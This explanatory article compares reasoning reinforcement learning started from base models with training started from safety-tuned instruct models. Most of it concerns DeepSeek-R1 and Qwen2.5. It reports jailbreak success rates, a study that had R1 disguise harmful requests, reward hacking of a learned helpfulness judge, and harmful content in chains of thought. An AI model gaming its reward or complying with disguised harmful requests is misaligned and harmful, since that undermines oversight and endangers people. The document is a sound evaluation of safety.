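# Starting reasoning reinforcement learning from base models or from safety-aligned instruct models

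## Base models, instruct models and how harmlessness is measured

Reasoning models are large language models that write out intermediate working, a "chain of thought", before they answer. Developers make them largely by reinforcement learning (RL) on problems with checkable solutions, mostly in mathematics and programming. The model attempts a problem several times, a program checks the results, and training makes the successful attempts more likely. This training can start from a raw pretrained model, as with DeepSeek-R1-Zero in 2025, or from a chat model that already refuses harmful requests, such as for help building a bomb. The choice matters for safety because the reward depends only on whether the answer is right, so it neither encourages the model to refuse harmful requests nor penalizes it for ceasing to refuse them.

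A base model is a language model after pretraining, the first phase of training, in which it learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) across a very large body of text. If a user types in a question, a base model continues the text, and it may write more questions instead of an answer.

Recent base models are less raw than this suggests. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) documents every training stage of an open model family from the Allen Institute for AI. The smaller base model, with 7 billion parameters, was pretrained on up to 5.9 trillion tokens, "midtrained" on 100 billion more, and then trained on a further 50 billion to extend the length of text it can handle. The midtraining data deliberately include instructions and written-out reasoning to prepare the model for later stages. *SimpleRL-Zoo* (Zeng, Huang and colleagues, 2025) found that the Qwen2.5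 base models already follow instructions fairly well, and attributes this to the synthetic data in their pretraining. So a base model may show some chat behaviour, perhaps including an occasional refusal, before anyone sets out to teach it.

An instruct model is a base model trained further to follow instructions in a chat format and, for the models discussed here, to refuse harmful requests. This training usually starts with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which trains the model to imitate example responses. The examples also teach the model a chat template, the fixed markers that separate the user's turn from the model's. Safety examples pair a harmful request with a refusal. Developers often follow SFT with preference training such as direct preference optimization (DPO), which makes the better of two responses to a prompt more likely relative to the worse one. A model trained to follow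 instructions but not to refuse harmful requests is called a helpful-only model.

### Reasoning reinforcement learning, step by step

Training begins with a prompt, such as an algebra problem, and the current model samples a group of answers to it. DeepSeek-AI (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1*, used 16 answers per question, and Zeng and colleagues used eight. A rule then scores each answer. For mathematics, a program compares the final result with the known solution, and for code, it runs a set of tests. This score is a verifiable reward, which involves no learned judge. DeepSeek-AI avoided learned judges for reasoning tasks because models in large-scale RL tend to find ways to get high scores from the judge without solving the problem. Zeng and colleagues gave 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. Mistral (2025), in *Magistral*, gave 0.1 for following the required format and 0.9 more for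 a correct answer.

Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), the algorithm behind all three projects, turns these rewards into advantages. In its standard form:

advantage = (reward − group mean) ÷ group standard deviation

Suppose that two of eight answers are correct. The rewards are 1, 1, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, with a mean of 0.25 and a standard deviation of about 0.433. Each correct answer gets an advantage of (1 − 0.25) ÷ 0.433, or about +1.73, and each wrong answer gets (0 − 0.25) ÷ 0.433, or about −0.58. If six of the eight are correct, each correct answer gets about +0.58 and each wrong answer gets about −1.73. If all eight are right or all eight are wrong, every reward equals the mean, so every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the group. Mistral's team therefore discarded such groups.

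The update raises the probability of the tokens in answers with a positive advantage and lowers it for the rest. A clipping rule limits how much one batch can change these probabilities. Zeng and colleagues set the limit to 0.2, so if a token in an answer with a positive advantage had a probability of 0.10 when the model sampled it, raising that probability above 0.12 brings no further gain. The cycle then repeats with new problems. DeepSeek-R1-Zero trained for 10,400 steps.

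Many recipes add a penalty for moving away from a reference model, normally a frozen copy of the starting checkpoint. The quantity to maximise becomes

expected reward − β × KL(trained model ‖ reference model)

where KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far two probability distributions lie apart and β sets the price of distance. This is the one place in the procedure where the starting point enters explicitly. If training starts from an instruct model, the penalty pulls towards a model that refuses; if it starts from a base model, the penalty pulls towards whatever the base model did. In practice the pull is weak. Zeng and colleagues set β to 0.0001 for models up to 14 billion parameters and 0.001 for larger ones. DeepSeek-AI used 0.001 and replaced the reference model with the latest trained model every 400 steps, so that the anchor travelled along with the ship. Mistral dropped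 the penalty, on the grounds that the model diverges substantially anyway and that keeping a reference copy costs computation. The RL stage of the Olmo 3 reasoning model has no penalty either, according to *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026).

Even so, a trained model can stay close to its origin because better mathematics requires few changes. *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (Zhang, Lu and Y., 2026) compared Qwen3-4B-Base with its RL-trained counterpart on 120 problems from AIME, an American school mathematics competition. The base model wrote the answers, and the trained model's token was used only where the two models' first choices differed, at roughly 4% of positions. This recovered 90.5% of the gain in accuracy. Refusals may not survive equally well, because a few tokens in the right place can redirect a whole answer. Forcing the base model to open with "Alright"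 recovered 35% of the gain, and "I can't help" and "Sure" also differ by only a few tokens.

### Two orders of training

The base-first pipeline runs from base model to reasoning RL to safety training. DeepSeek-R1-Zero went through only the first two stages. For the finished model, DeepSeek-R1, the developers added a harmlessness reward only in the last RL stage. The instruct-first pipeline runs from base model to instruction and safety tuning to reasoning RL. Magistral Medium, from June 2025, followed this order. Mistral took its existing chat model, Mistral Medium 3 Instruct, and applied RL alone, without first training it on reasoning examples. Accuracy on the 2024 AIME rose from 26.8% to 73.6%. Scores for instruction following and function calling barely changed (86.8 to 87.4 and 87.2 to 87.4), which is weak evidence that chat training survives reasoning RL, though neither score measures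 refusal.

Zero RL applies reasoning RL directly to a base model, with no SFT first. Although a base model is harder to work with, DeepSeek-AI chose this approach because it hypothesized that human-written reasoning would confine the model to human patterns. Ettinger and colleagues chose it so that they could study what the base model contributes to the result of RL, using open pretraining data and no fine-tuning in between.

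Zeng and colleagues supply the best experimental argument. They ran zero RL on ten base models, using about 8,000 school and competition problems for each, and accuracy improved in all ten. To test the effect of doing SFT first, they fine-tuned Mistral-Small-24B on OpenHermes-2.5, a general instruction dataset, for varying numbers of steps, and gave every resulting checkpoint the same RL. With no SFT, the average over six mathematics benchmarks reached 49.6%. It reached 48.2% after 10 steps of SFT, 44.6% after 20, 38.9% after 200, and 34.0% after 4,000. At 512 examples per step, 20 steps cover only about 10,000 examples, a small fraction of the dataset.

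A companion experiment that fine-tuned models on about 15,000 short mathematical solutions suggests a reason. The fine-tuned models began RL with higher accuracy but reached a lower peak, and they developed less of the behaviour that makes long reasoning useful: checking intermediate results, working through cases, and abandoning a failed approach. After 500 steps of SFT, checking and working through cases declined markedly late in RL. Imitating short, tidy solutions seems to narrow the range of approaches the model tries, which limits what RL can reinforce.

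It is less clear how widely this argument applies. Both datasets consisted of conventional responses, not long chains of thought, and Zeng and colleagues suggest that a better-designed warm-up might avoid the damage. Mistral's results support this. A smaller Mistral model that first imitated long reasoning traces from Magistral Medium (a "cold start") and then went through RL scored 70.7% on the 2024 AIME, against 65.8% with RL alone. Magistral Medium itself, which began as an instruct model, scored slightly higher than DeepSeek-R1-Zero on the same test, 73.6% to 71.0%, although the underlying models differ too much for a fair comparison. Zeng and colleagues also did not fine-tune on refusals specifically. Their finding gives developers a reason to postpone ordinary SFT, and this postpones safety training too because the two are usually done together.

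### Counting harmful answers

The harmful-compliance rate is the share of harmful requests that a model substantively fulfils. Latif, Dailey and colleagues (2026) call this the "unsafe rate" in *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs*. They give each request and response to a second language model, the judge, which marks the response unsafe if it gives real assistance towards the harmful end. They take their requests from two public collections, SORRY-Bench (440 prompts in 44 categories) and AILuminate (1,200 prompts).

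The refusal rate is the share of requests that a model declines. The refusal rate and the harmful-compliance rate need not add up to 100%, because a model can also answer a harmless version of the question, wander off the subject or produce nonsense. A judge that checks for real assistance counts all of these responses as safe. Some studies use a simpler method and search for stock phrases. *Safety Offset Learning* (2026) counts a response as a refusal if it contains a phrase such as "I cannot" or "I'm sorry", and counts every other response to a harmful prompt towards the "attack success rate". If a base model responds to a bomb-making question with gibberish, this method therefore counts the response as a successful attack.

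Over-refusal, the refusal of harmless requests, needs its own test because a model that refuses everything has a perfect harmful-compliance rate of zero. *Do LLMs Follow Their Own Rules?* (2026) combines SORRY-Bench with two datasets that test for over-refusal: XSTest, which mixes safe and unsafe prompts, and OR-Bench, whose prompts look toxic but are benign.

### Starting level, drift and repair

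Asking which starting point is safer conflates three quantities. The starting level is the harmful-compliance rate of the checkpoint where reasoning RL begins. Safety drift is the change in that rate over the RL stage. Repair is the reduction that later safety training must achieve to bring the rate to an acceptable level, together with the data that training needs and the over-refusal and loss of reasoning ability (the "safety tax") it causes. *Breaking the Safety-Capability Tradeoff* (Cho, Song and colleagues, 2025), which also scores some of the SimpleRL-Zoo models for harm, defines drift as the absolute difference between the safety of the trained model and that of its reference model. Keeping the sign is more useful, since a model can also become safer.

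The following numbers are invented, and both models aim for the same final rate of 8%.

| | Start from base | Start from instruct |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful-compliance rate before RL | 40% | 5% |
| Safety drift | +5 points | +15 points |
| Harmful-compliance rate after RL | 45% | 20% |
| Repair needed to reach 8% | −37 points | −12 points |

The instruct model drifts three times as far as the base model but still ends up less than half as harmful. Reporting only drift would therefore favour the base model, while reporting only final rates would favour the instruct model and hide the fact that RL had quadrupled its harmful answers. In the repair row, the base model's 37 points may not take three times as much training to remove as the instruct model's 12, because a model that has never had safety training may respond quickly to a small amount of it. This would have to be tested, since it can't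 be calculated from the rates.

### Comparing unlike models

Many flaws in a harmlessness test cancel out when it is used to measure drift, because the same model is tested twice, but they often remain when the test is used to compare the starting levels of a base model and an instruct model.

The prompt format is the most obvious difficulty. Zeng and colleagues gave their weaker base models a bare "Question" and "Answer" layout because a chat-style prompt led them to produce irrelevant or nonsensical text. Latif and colleagues also tested the Olmo 3 base model with a plain text-completion format and the later checkpoints with their own chat templates. This tests each model roughly as people would use it, but differences in score then reflect both training and format. Cho and colleagues instead used one minimal template, ending in "Let's think step by step", for every model. This keeps the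 format constant, but the instruct models then face harmful requests outside the format in which they learned to refuse. Both approaches are valid for different questions, but the second probably makes instruct models look worse than they are in use.

A system prompt, the instructions given to a model before a conversation, can matter as much. The *Llama-3.1-FoundationAI-SecurityLLM-Reasoning-8B Technical Report* (2026) describes a cybersecurity model that had no dedicated safety training beyond basic instruction tuning. With a suitable system prompt, it passed 93% of safety tests, close to the related instruct model's 95%, so a high score doesn't necessarily mean that a model would refuse reliably without the prompt.

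Rates also depend on the judge, and the gap between judges varies by model. Latif and colleagues tested the small Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct and the much larger Claude Opus 4.8 on SORRY-Bench. Their rates were 5.7% and 5.5% with a general-purpose judge, but 13.1% and 23.2% with the benchmark's own judge. Rates from studies that used different judges therefore should not be ranked together.

Missing answers can make a model look safer than it is. Base models often fail to stop, and reasoning models can use up their token allowance while still thinking. VibeThinker-3B, a small open reasoning model, produced a final answer to only 765 of the 1,200 AILuminate prompts, and 140 of those answers were unsafe. That is 18.3% of the answers given, or 11.7% of all prompts if the missing answers count as safe. Latif and colleagues reject the lower figure because running out of tokens is not refusing. Incoherent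 text can have the same effect. When they raised the randomness of one Olmo 3 instruct checkpoint far enough, its output degenerated, so its score from the SORRY-Bench judge fell to a perfect 0%.

Measured harmlessness also depends on whether a study scores the chain of thought. A reasoning model can write harmful instructions there and then refuse in its answer. Latif and colleagues found unsafe content in the chain of thought of 20.8% of VibeThinker-3B's responses to AILuminate. A chat model that answers directly has no chain of thought, so a study that scores only answers before RL but also scores the chain of thought afterwards will overstate the drift.

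## DeepSeek-R1-Zero and R1: reasoning first, harmlessness afterwards

DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, made the base-first route famous in January 2025, when it released R1-Zero together with R1, which also had safety training. While building R1, DeepSeek went back to the base model twice and used R1-Zero mainly as a source of worked examples. The two models therefore differ in more than safety training, and comparing them does not isolate its effect.

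### From DeepSeek-V3-Base to R1-Zero

Both models started from DeepSeek-V3-Base, which has 671 billion parameters (37 billion active per token) and was pretrained on 14.8 trillion tokens of text. The supplement to the *Nature* version of DeepSeek-AI's *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (2025) describes this text as ordinary web pages and e-books, with no deliberately added synthetic data. However, DeepSeek found that some pages contained many answers written by OpenAI's models, so V3-Base may have learned some refusals from them before RL began.

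For RL, DeepSeek wrapped every question in a short template describing a conversation in which an assistant first reasons and then answers, with each part inside its own pair of tags. The template contains no instruction about harmful requests. According to *DeepSeek-R1*, the developers fixed only this structure so that they could observe what RL did by itself. The reward gave equal weight to answering correctly and using the tags.

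Each step of R1-Zero's training used 32 questions. Answers could run to 32,768 tokens for the first 8,200 steps and to twice that for the remaining 2,200. Accuracy on the 2024 AIME rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, which is higher than Magistral Medium's 73.6%, though Mistral's comparison used an older figure of 71.0% for R1-Zero. Training R1-Zero took about 101,000 GPU-hours, compared with 41,000 for training R1 and 5,000 for creating R1's fine-tuning data.

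R1-Zero became better at mathematics but worse at following instructions than its base model. On IFEval, which tests whether a model obeys instructions that a program can check, V3-Base scored 58.6% and R1-Zero 46.6%. DeepSeek-V3, the chat model built from the same base, scored 86.1%. A model that follows instructions badly may also follow harmful ones badly, but a better prompt or a little fine-tuning might remove this incompetence.

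R1-Zero never received a demonstration of a refusal, a reward for declining a request or a penalty for a dangerous answer. Its prompts also seem to have included nothing harmful, though this is slightly less certain because the paper doesn't account for all of them. Training ran for 10,400 steps of 32 questions each, or about 333,000 questions. DeepSeek counts this as 1.6 passes through the data, which implies about 208,000 distinct questions. The paper lists only about 80,000 reasoning prompts (26,000 in mathematics, 17,000 in code, 22,000 in science and 15,000 in logic), plus 8,000 bug-fixing problems. The rest were presumably similar, since a rule had to be able to score them.

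The effect of all this on harmlessness is unknown. DeepSeek's safety report doesn't cover R1-Zero, V3-Base or the intermediate checkpoints of R1, and nobody else appears to have published a harmful-compliance rate for R1-Zero. Both the starting level of safety and the change during RL are therefore missing for the best-known zero-RL model. DeepSeek added safety details in response to *Nature*'s reviewers, according to Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper*. *Why Did I Criticize That AI Paper*, a post by a critic of the published version, still lists limited safety evaluations among the paper's shortcomings.

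### How DeepSeek built R1

R1-Zero reasoned well, but its output was hard to read and sometimes mixed English and Chinese within one chain of thought. DeepSeek built R1 to fix these problems. The table lists the checkpoints in order, with scores from the *DeepSeek-R1* paper.

| Checkpoint | Training that produced it | Safety content | IFEval | AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero | V3-Base, then reasoning RL | None | 46.6% | 77.9% |
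| R1 Dev1 | V3-Base, then SFT on thousands of cold-start examples | None described | 71.7% | 59.0% |
| R1 Dev2 | Dev1, then reasoning RL | None | 72.0% | 74.0% |
| R1 Dev3 | V3-Base, then SFT on about 800,000 examples | Possible, through reused chat data | 78.1% | 78.1% |
| R1 | Dev3, then RL with mixed rewards | Safety reward in the last 400 steps | 83.3% | 79.8% |

DeepSeek built the cold-start examples from R1-Zero outputs that had correct answers and a readable format. Human annotators rewrote some of them in a conversational style, a language model rewrote more in the same style, and people checked the results. DeepSeek calls the resulting style of thinking "human-aligned", but the term refers to tone and readability.

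The next stage trained Dev1 with the same kind of RL as R1-Zero, plus a reward for keeping the chain of thought in a single language. AIME accuracy rose by 15 points while IFEval hardly changed, the same pattern as in Magistral Medium.

DeepSeek then used Dev2 to write solutions to a large set of problems and kept about 600,000 correct ones. It discarded chains of thought that mixed languages or contained long paragraphs or blocks of code. DeepSeek's description mentions no filter for harmful content. It added about 200,000 examples of other tasks, such as writing, translation, factual questions and questions about the model itself, and took some of them from V3's fine-tuning data.

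At this point DeepSeek set Dev2's weights aside and fine-tuned V3-Base on the combined examples, as Marjanović, Patel and colleagues (2025) point out in *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology*. Because of this restart, if RL had made Dev2 more willing to help with harmful requests, the change could reach R1 only through the text of the solutions Dev2 wrote, most of which concern mathematics and code. Any safety drift that RL caused directly in R1's own weights must have come from the final RL stage.

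### Where safety training enters

That final stage lasted 1,700 steps. For the first 1,300, DeepSeek used no general instruction data or reward models. In the last 400, it added prompts for helpfulness and harmlessness and used two reward models to score the answers.

DeepSeek trained the safety reward model on responses to 106,000 prompts, with each response labelled safe or unsafe. The model scores one response at a time, including the chain of thought, so R1 could lose reward for dangerous reasoning that ended in a polite refusal. The helpfulness model scores only the final answer. DeepSeek assigned each general prompt to either the helpfulness set (66,000 prompts) or the harmlessness set (12,000).

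R1 probably did not see most of those 12,000 prompts. DeepSeek kept most settings from the earlier RL stage, and if these included the batch of 32 questions, 400 steps would cover 12,800 questions in total, including those on mathematics, code and helpfulness. DeepSeek kept the period short because longer training against the learned judges led to reward hacking, in which the helpfulness reward kept rising while performance on Codeforces, a programming contest site, fell. A weakness in the helpfulness judge therefore partly limited R1's safety training.

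The stage was short but changed the model a good deal. On AlpacaEval 2.0, which uses a language model to estimate which answers people would prefer, the score rose from 62.1% for Dev3 to 87.6% for R1. AIME accuracy also rose slightly, so there is no sign of a safety tax here. However, the same stage continued to reward correct mathematics, which could have hidden one.

R1 may also have learned to refuse earlier, from the chat data that DeepSeek reused from V3. The description of that data mentions no safety examples, but R1's behaviour on political questions hints that it included something similar. In *R1dacted*, Naseh, Chaudhari and colleagues (2025) collected about 10,030 English prompts on topics sensitive in China that R1 would not answer normally, after removing prompts that other companies' models treated as unsafe. R1 gave a stock statement favourable to China in 97.3% of cases and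 refused outright in the rest. Both kinds of response came with an empty chain of thought, even when the researchers ran the model locally. V3 behaved this way less often.

R1 can't have learned to refuse from a reward for correct mathematics. The empty chain of thought suggests that it learned by imitation, since DeepSeek's fine-tuning data included simple exchanges without reasoning, but the safety reward could have had the same effect. The refusals were also shallow, and a jailbreak (a prompt designed to get round a model's training) defeated them in about 98% of cases.

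### DeepSeek's own safety results

In its safety report, *DeepSeek-R1* tests R1 with and without the "risk control system" that DeepSeek runs on its own service. The system checks each user's message against a list of risky keywords. If one matches, it sends the exchange to V3 with a list of 11 safety standards and uses V3's judgment to decide whether to withdraw the answer. The downloadable model doesn't include this filter, so only the unfiltered results are evidence of what training achieved.

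DeepSeek wrote 20 Chinese questions for each of 28 kinds of harm and translated them into English, for a total of 1,120. GPT-4o sorted the models' answers into safe, unsafe and rejected. A safe answer engages with the question and warns of the risks, while a bare refusal counts as rejected. For the jailbreak test, DeepSeek randomly combined these questions with 2,232 jailbreak templates.

| | R1 alone | R1 with filter | V3 alone | V3 with filter |
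|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct questions: unsafe | 25.2% | 8.5% | 17.6% | 5.3% |
| Direct questions: rejected | 5.6% | 27.3% | 8.1% | 25.4% |
| Jailbreaks: unsafe | 85.9% | 4.3% | 36.4% | 2.3% |
| Jailbreaks: rejected | 1.9% | 87.3% | 8.9% | 46.5% |

On direct questions, R1 gives unsafe answers moderately more often than V3, at a rate close to the 22.0% that DeepSeek measured for GPT-4o. Under jailbreaks, the gap between R1 and V3 grows from 7.6 percentage points to 49.5, and R1 gives an unsafe answer about six times in seven. With the filter on, nearly all of this disappears from the results, and R1 even looks safer under jailbreaks than on direct questions, because the system rejects most of the jailbreak attempts.

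The filter also explains DeepSeek's claim in the report that R1 does exceptionally well on illegal and criminal behaviour. R1's unsafe rate there is 6.6% with the filter, the lowest of the four broad categories, but 28.9% without it, against 17.3% for V3. Without the filter, R1 does worst on the category that covers physical harm, psychological harm and invasions of privacy (32.5%, against 17.5% for V3) and about as well as V3 on discrimination (19.7% against 20.3%).

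The gap is smaller on the report's public benchmarks. Without the filter, R1's safety score averaged 85.9% across six of them, and V3's averaged 91.5%. Almost all of the difference comes from HarmBench, a collection of harmful requests, where R1 scored 35.0% and V3 67.0%. DeepSeek attributes R1's low score to copyright, since R1 readily writes out the lyrics of famous songs. That explanation understates the effect of the visible chain of thought. When DeepSeek hid it and scored only the final answer, R1's score rose to 58.0%, closing 23 points of the 32-point gap with V3.

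DeepSeek also translated its questions into 50 languages and gave full marks for a safe answer, four-fifths for a rejection and none for an unsafe answer. On their own, R1 scored 74.2% and V3 75.3%. Under the same scoring, R1 gets about 74% and V3 about 81% in Chinese and English. V3's advantage may therefore be largely limited to the two languages in which DeepSeek does most of its training.

### R1 against V3 in outside tests

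Early outside tests often compared R1 with other companies' models. *o3-mini vs DeepSeek-R1* (2025), for example, found that R1 gave about ten times as many unsafe responses as OpenAI's o3-mini. The two models differ in many ways, so a result like this is weak evidence about the effect of training order. V3 is a better comparison because it shares R1's base model, size and developer.

Marjanović and colleagues made that comparison with 200 HarmBench requests in six categories, sent without jailbreaks. Llama Guard, a classifier for detecting unsafe text, flagged 30.0% of R1's responses as harmful and 18.0% of V3's. The rates were lower for two much smaller instruct models, at 13.5% for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and 0.5% for Gemma-2-9B-Instruct. The published percentages imply the following counts.

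| Category | Requests | Harmful responses, R1 | Harmful responses, V3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical and biological weapons, drugs | 28 | 13 (46.4%) | 1 (3.6%) |
| Cybercrime | 40 | 17 (42.5%) | 14 (35.0%) |
| Harassment | 19 | 1 (5.3%) | 1 (5.3%) |
| Illegal activity | 58 | 7 (12.1%) | 2 (3.4%) |
| Misinformation | 34 | 20 (58.8%) | 17 (50.0%) |
| General harm | 21 | 2 (9.5%) | 1 (4.8%) |
| All | 200 | 60 (30.0%) | 36 (18.0%) |

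R1 gave 24 more harmful responses than V3, and half of that difference came from the 28 requests about weapons and drugs. In the other categories the two models are fairly close, and V3 complied with half of the misinformation requests. The samples are small, so the overall gap of 12 points could plausibly be anywhere from about 4 to 20 if the two sets of responses are treated as independent. But none of the six categories covers copyright, so DeepSeek's explanation for R1's poor HarmBench score can't be complete.

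The RL data may be one reason for the concentration in chemistry and biology. About 46.5% of R1's 22,000 science questions concern chemistry and 30.7% biology, roughly 17,000 in total, and the reward for each depended only on choosing the right option. Thousands of rewards for answering technical chemistry questions might weaken a tendency to decline dangerous ones. This is a guess, and testing it would require retraining the model without those questions.

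The two studies found very different gaps between R1 and V3 under jailbreaks. Marjanović and colleagues gave R1 four known jailbreaks as examples and asked it to disguise each harmful request in a similar way. With these attacks, R1's harmful-compliance rate rose to 72.5% and V3's to 66.0%, a gap of 6.5 points, compared with 49.5 points with DeepSeek's templates. Gemma's rate rose from 0.5% on direct requests to 73.0%. R1's extreme weakness in DeepSeek's test may therefore be specific to that kind of template, and the Gemma result shows that a model that almost never complies with direct harmful requests can still comply with most of them when they are well disguised.

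*Safety Evaluation of DeepSeek Models in Chinese Contexts* (2025) found the opposite order for R1 and V3 on Chinese-language questions. R1 refused 67.60% of risky questions and V3 refused 59.83%, while harmful answers were rare from both (0% for R1 and 0.43% for V3). The two models differ mainly in how often they decline these questions, and a higher refusal rate doesn't necessarily mean that a model would be safer with the technical requests in HarmBench.

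### Why this does not test the starting point

DeepSeek trained R1 and the instruct model V3 separately from V3-Base, and did not put V3 through R1's reasoning RL. A comparison of R1 with V3 is therefore between a reasoning model and a chat model. Testing the effect of the starting point would require two reasoning models, one trained from V3-Base and one from V3, with the same problems, rewards and number of steps. DeepSeek has not published such a version of V3. Marjanović and colleagues describe V3 as R1's "base counterpart", but they mean the chat model, so their result doesn't measure drift from the base model either.

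V3 and R1 also contributed to each other's training. DeepSeek trained R1 on part of V3's fine-tuning data, and used V3 to help write R1's cold-start examples and to choose between answers when training the helpfulness reward model. DeepSeek used an R1 model to teach V3 to reason, so V3 is not a clean example of a model without reasoning training. *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) shows that the same method raised the older V2.5's accuracy on MATH-500, a set of competition problems, from 74.6% to 83.2%.

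Their safety training also differed. V3 went through a conventional chat pipeline that used its own judgments of open-ended answers as alignment feedback. R1 received a safety reward for at most 400 steps, after long training on mathematics and code. Marjanović and colleagues find its harmful answers unsurprising because, they say, R1 had no extensive safety training. If they are right, R1's extra harmful answers could come from too little safety training, the reasoning RL itself, or both, and comparing the finished models can't show how much each contributed. Safety scores for Dev3 and for the checkpoint at step 1,300 of the final stage would separate the effect of the reasoning RL from that of the safety reward.

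Results from later versions suggest that training a model to reason doesn't inevitably produce the gap. *FlagEval Findings Report* (2025) tested updated models on 120 harmful prompts, and attacks succeeded on 30.0% with R1-0528 and 30.8% with V3-0324, a difference of one prompt. On 96 jailbreak prompts, the reasoning model did better, with attacks succeeding on 39.6% against 66.7% for V3-0324. DeepSeek-V3.1 also resisted jailbreaks better when it reasoned first, with attacks succeeding on 25.0% of prompts, compared with 34.4% when it did not. The gap could have closed because R1 improved or because V3 got worse, and comparing the updated models only with each other can't show which.

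## Qwen2.5: similar reinforcement learning from base and instruct checkpoints

Qwen2.5, a family of open models that Alibaba released in 2024, comes closer than DeepSeek's models to allowing a direct comparison of base and instruct starting points. Alibaba published both versions, and different groups have since applied similar reasoning RL to each. Cho and colleagues measured how harmful several of these models were before and after that training. They pooled the results and concluded that RL with verifiable rewards leaves safety intact. When the results are separated by starting point, harmful compliance rose slightly from the general base model and from the instruct models, and only a base model specialised in mathematics became much less harmful.

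### Six training runs

Three of the six RL runs started from base models. Zeng and colleagues had trained two of these for their SimpleRL-Zoo collection, one from the general Qwen2.5-7B and one from Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which Alibaba had trained further on mathematical text. Cho and colleagues trained the third, also from Qwen2.5-Math-7B, with REINFORCE++, an alternative to GRPO. The other three started from instruct models. Cho and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on mathematics with GRPO and also tested CodeR1, which other researchers had trained with GRPO on programming problems.

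The most useful comparison is between the general 7B base model and the 7B instruct model, both trained on mathematics. Both runs used GRPO, rewarded correct answers and set the KL coefficient to 0.0001, but they used different training problems. Zeng and colleagues used the harder problems from MATH, a collection of competition questions. Cho and colleagues report in their main text that they trained on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, but in their appendix that they trained on MATH at all levels of difficulty.

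This discrepancy affects how much the instruct model could have learned. Before RL, it solved 91.4% of GSM8K test problems. If it did about as well on the training problems, all eight answers would have been correct in at least 49% of its groups, and the model learns nothing from such groups. On MATH, where it scored 77.2%, the corresponding minimum is 13%.

The prompts also differed in an unexpected way. Zeng and colleagues trained the 7B base model in Qwen's chat template, with a system message, because it already followed instructions well enough. Cho and colleagues trained their models with a plain prompt that ends in "Let's think step by step." The instruct model therefore learned to reason outside the chat format in which Alibaba had taught it to refuse.

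CodeR1 is a weaker comparison because its "before" measurement comes from the wrong model. Cho and colleagues compare it with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, but according to the project's own page, ganler's *Code-R1*, training started from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct-1M, a separate version for very long inputs. The measured change therefore includes any difference between the two instruct models as well as the effect of RL.

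### Five sets of harmful requests and two judges

The test contains 1,418 requests. I-BeaverTails, a broad sample of harmful instructions, supplies 1,000 of them (71%), so it largely determines any average over all the requests. I-CoNa has 178 instructions to produce hate speech, I-PhysicalSafety has 100 instructions that could lead to injury, Q-Harm has 100 harmful questions, and I-Controversial has 40 requests on polarising subjects such as immigration.

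Two automatic judges evaluate the responses. The HarmBench classifier labels each response "yes" or "no" for harmful compliance, and its instructions exclude vague or very short responses. The harmful-compliance rate is the share of responses labeled "yes". The second judge, a smaller model based on DeBERTa, scores each exchange from 0 (safest) to 4 (most harmful).

Every model received the requests in the plain layout that Cho and colleagues also used for training. This layout probably inflates the instruct models' rates, because it starts the answer with "Let's think step by step", where a refusal would normally begin. Cho and colleagues found that removing the phrase changed their 32B model's harm scores.

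### Results by starting point

In the table below, the columns for all requests average the five published results, weighted by the number of requests in each set. This reproduces the pooled averages that Cho and colleagues report. Rates come from the HarmBench classifier, and the last column shows the change on the DeBERTa judge's 0-to-4 scale.

| Starting checkpoint and RL | I-BeaverTails rate | Rate on all requests | Change in rate | Change in score |
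|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B base, mathematics | 26.1% → 28.2% | 26.0% → 28.6% | +2.6 points | −0.06 |
| 7B mathematics base, GRPO | 62.6% → 52.6% | 59.8% → 51.0% | −8.8 points | −0.04 |
| 7B mathematics base, REINFORCE++ | 62.6% → 38.0% | 59.8% → 39.4% | −20.4 points | −0.09 |
| 7B instruct, mathematics | 14.3% → 17.1% | 14.5% → 16.9% | +2.3 points | +0.09 |
| 7B instruct, code (CodeR1) | 14.3% → 14.9% | 14.5% → 15.2% | +0.6 points | −0.21 |
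| 32B instruct, mathematics | 9.9% → 15.7% | 9.8% → 13.8% | +4.0 points | +0.19 |

At 7 billion parameters, harmful compliance rose by almost the same amount from both starting points. The base model's harmful compliance was 11.5 points higher than the instruct model's before RL and 11.8 points higher afterwards. On this measure, the instruct model kept its advantage from earlier safety training.

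On the DeBERTa judge's scores, where lower is safer, the instruct model lost part of its safety advantage during reinforcement learning. Its score rose from 1.36 to 1.45, while the base model's fell slightly, from 1.70 to 1.64. The instruct model still finished safer, but the gap shrank from 0.34 to 0.19.

Neither change at 7B is large enough on its own to distinguish from chance. The 32B instruct model changed more clearly, and both judges scored it as more harmful after RL. Its rate on I-BeaverTails rose from 9.9% to 15.7%, but its rate on the other four sets combined went from 9.6% to 9.3%, so RL did not weaken its refusals on every set. The 7B base model's rate rose less on I-BeaverTails (2.1 points) than on the other four sets (3.9 points). Its largest increase was on requests involving physical danger, from 45% to 55%.

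The instruct models ended safest in every comparison. All three finished below 17% on the full set of requests, while the three models that started from a base checkpoint finished between 28.6% and 51.0%. Both this ordering and the wide gap between the two base models existed before RL. The gap presumably comes from differences in their pretraining data.

### How the mathematics model produces the pooled result

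Cho and colleagues report that RL lowered the harmful-compliance rate by 3.2 points on average (95% confidence interval −4.1 to −2.3). They tested whether the rate increased on average over all six runs and found no sign of an increase. But the rate fell only in the two runs from the mathematics base model, by 8.8 and 20.4 points, and rose in the other four.

Without those two runs, the average increase is about 2.4 points. If the responses are treated as independent, the plausible range is roughly 1 to 4 points, so the increase is small but probably real. The average DeBERTa score barely changes in the remaining runs. The evidence suggests that RL caused little drift in these models, but not that it caused none or made them safer.

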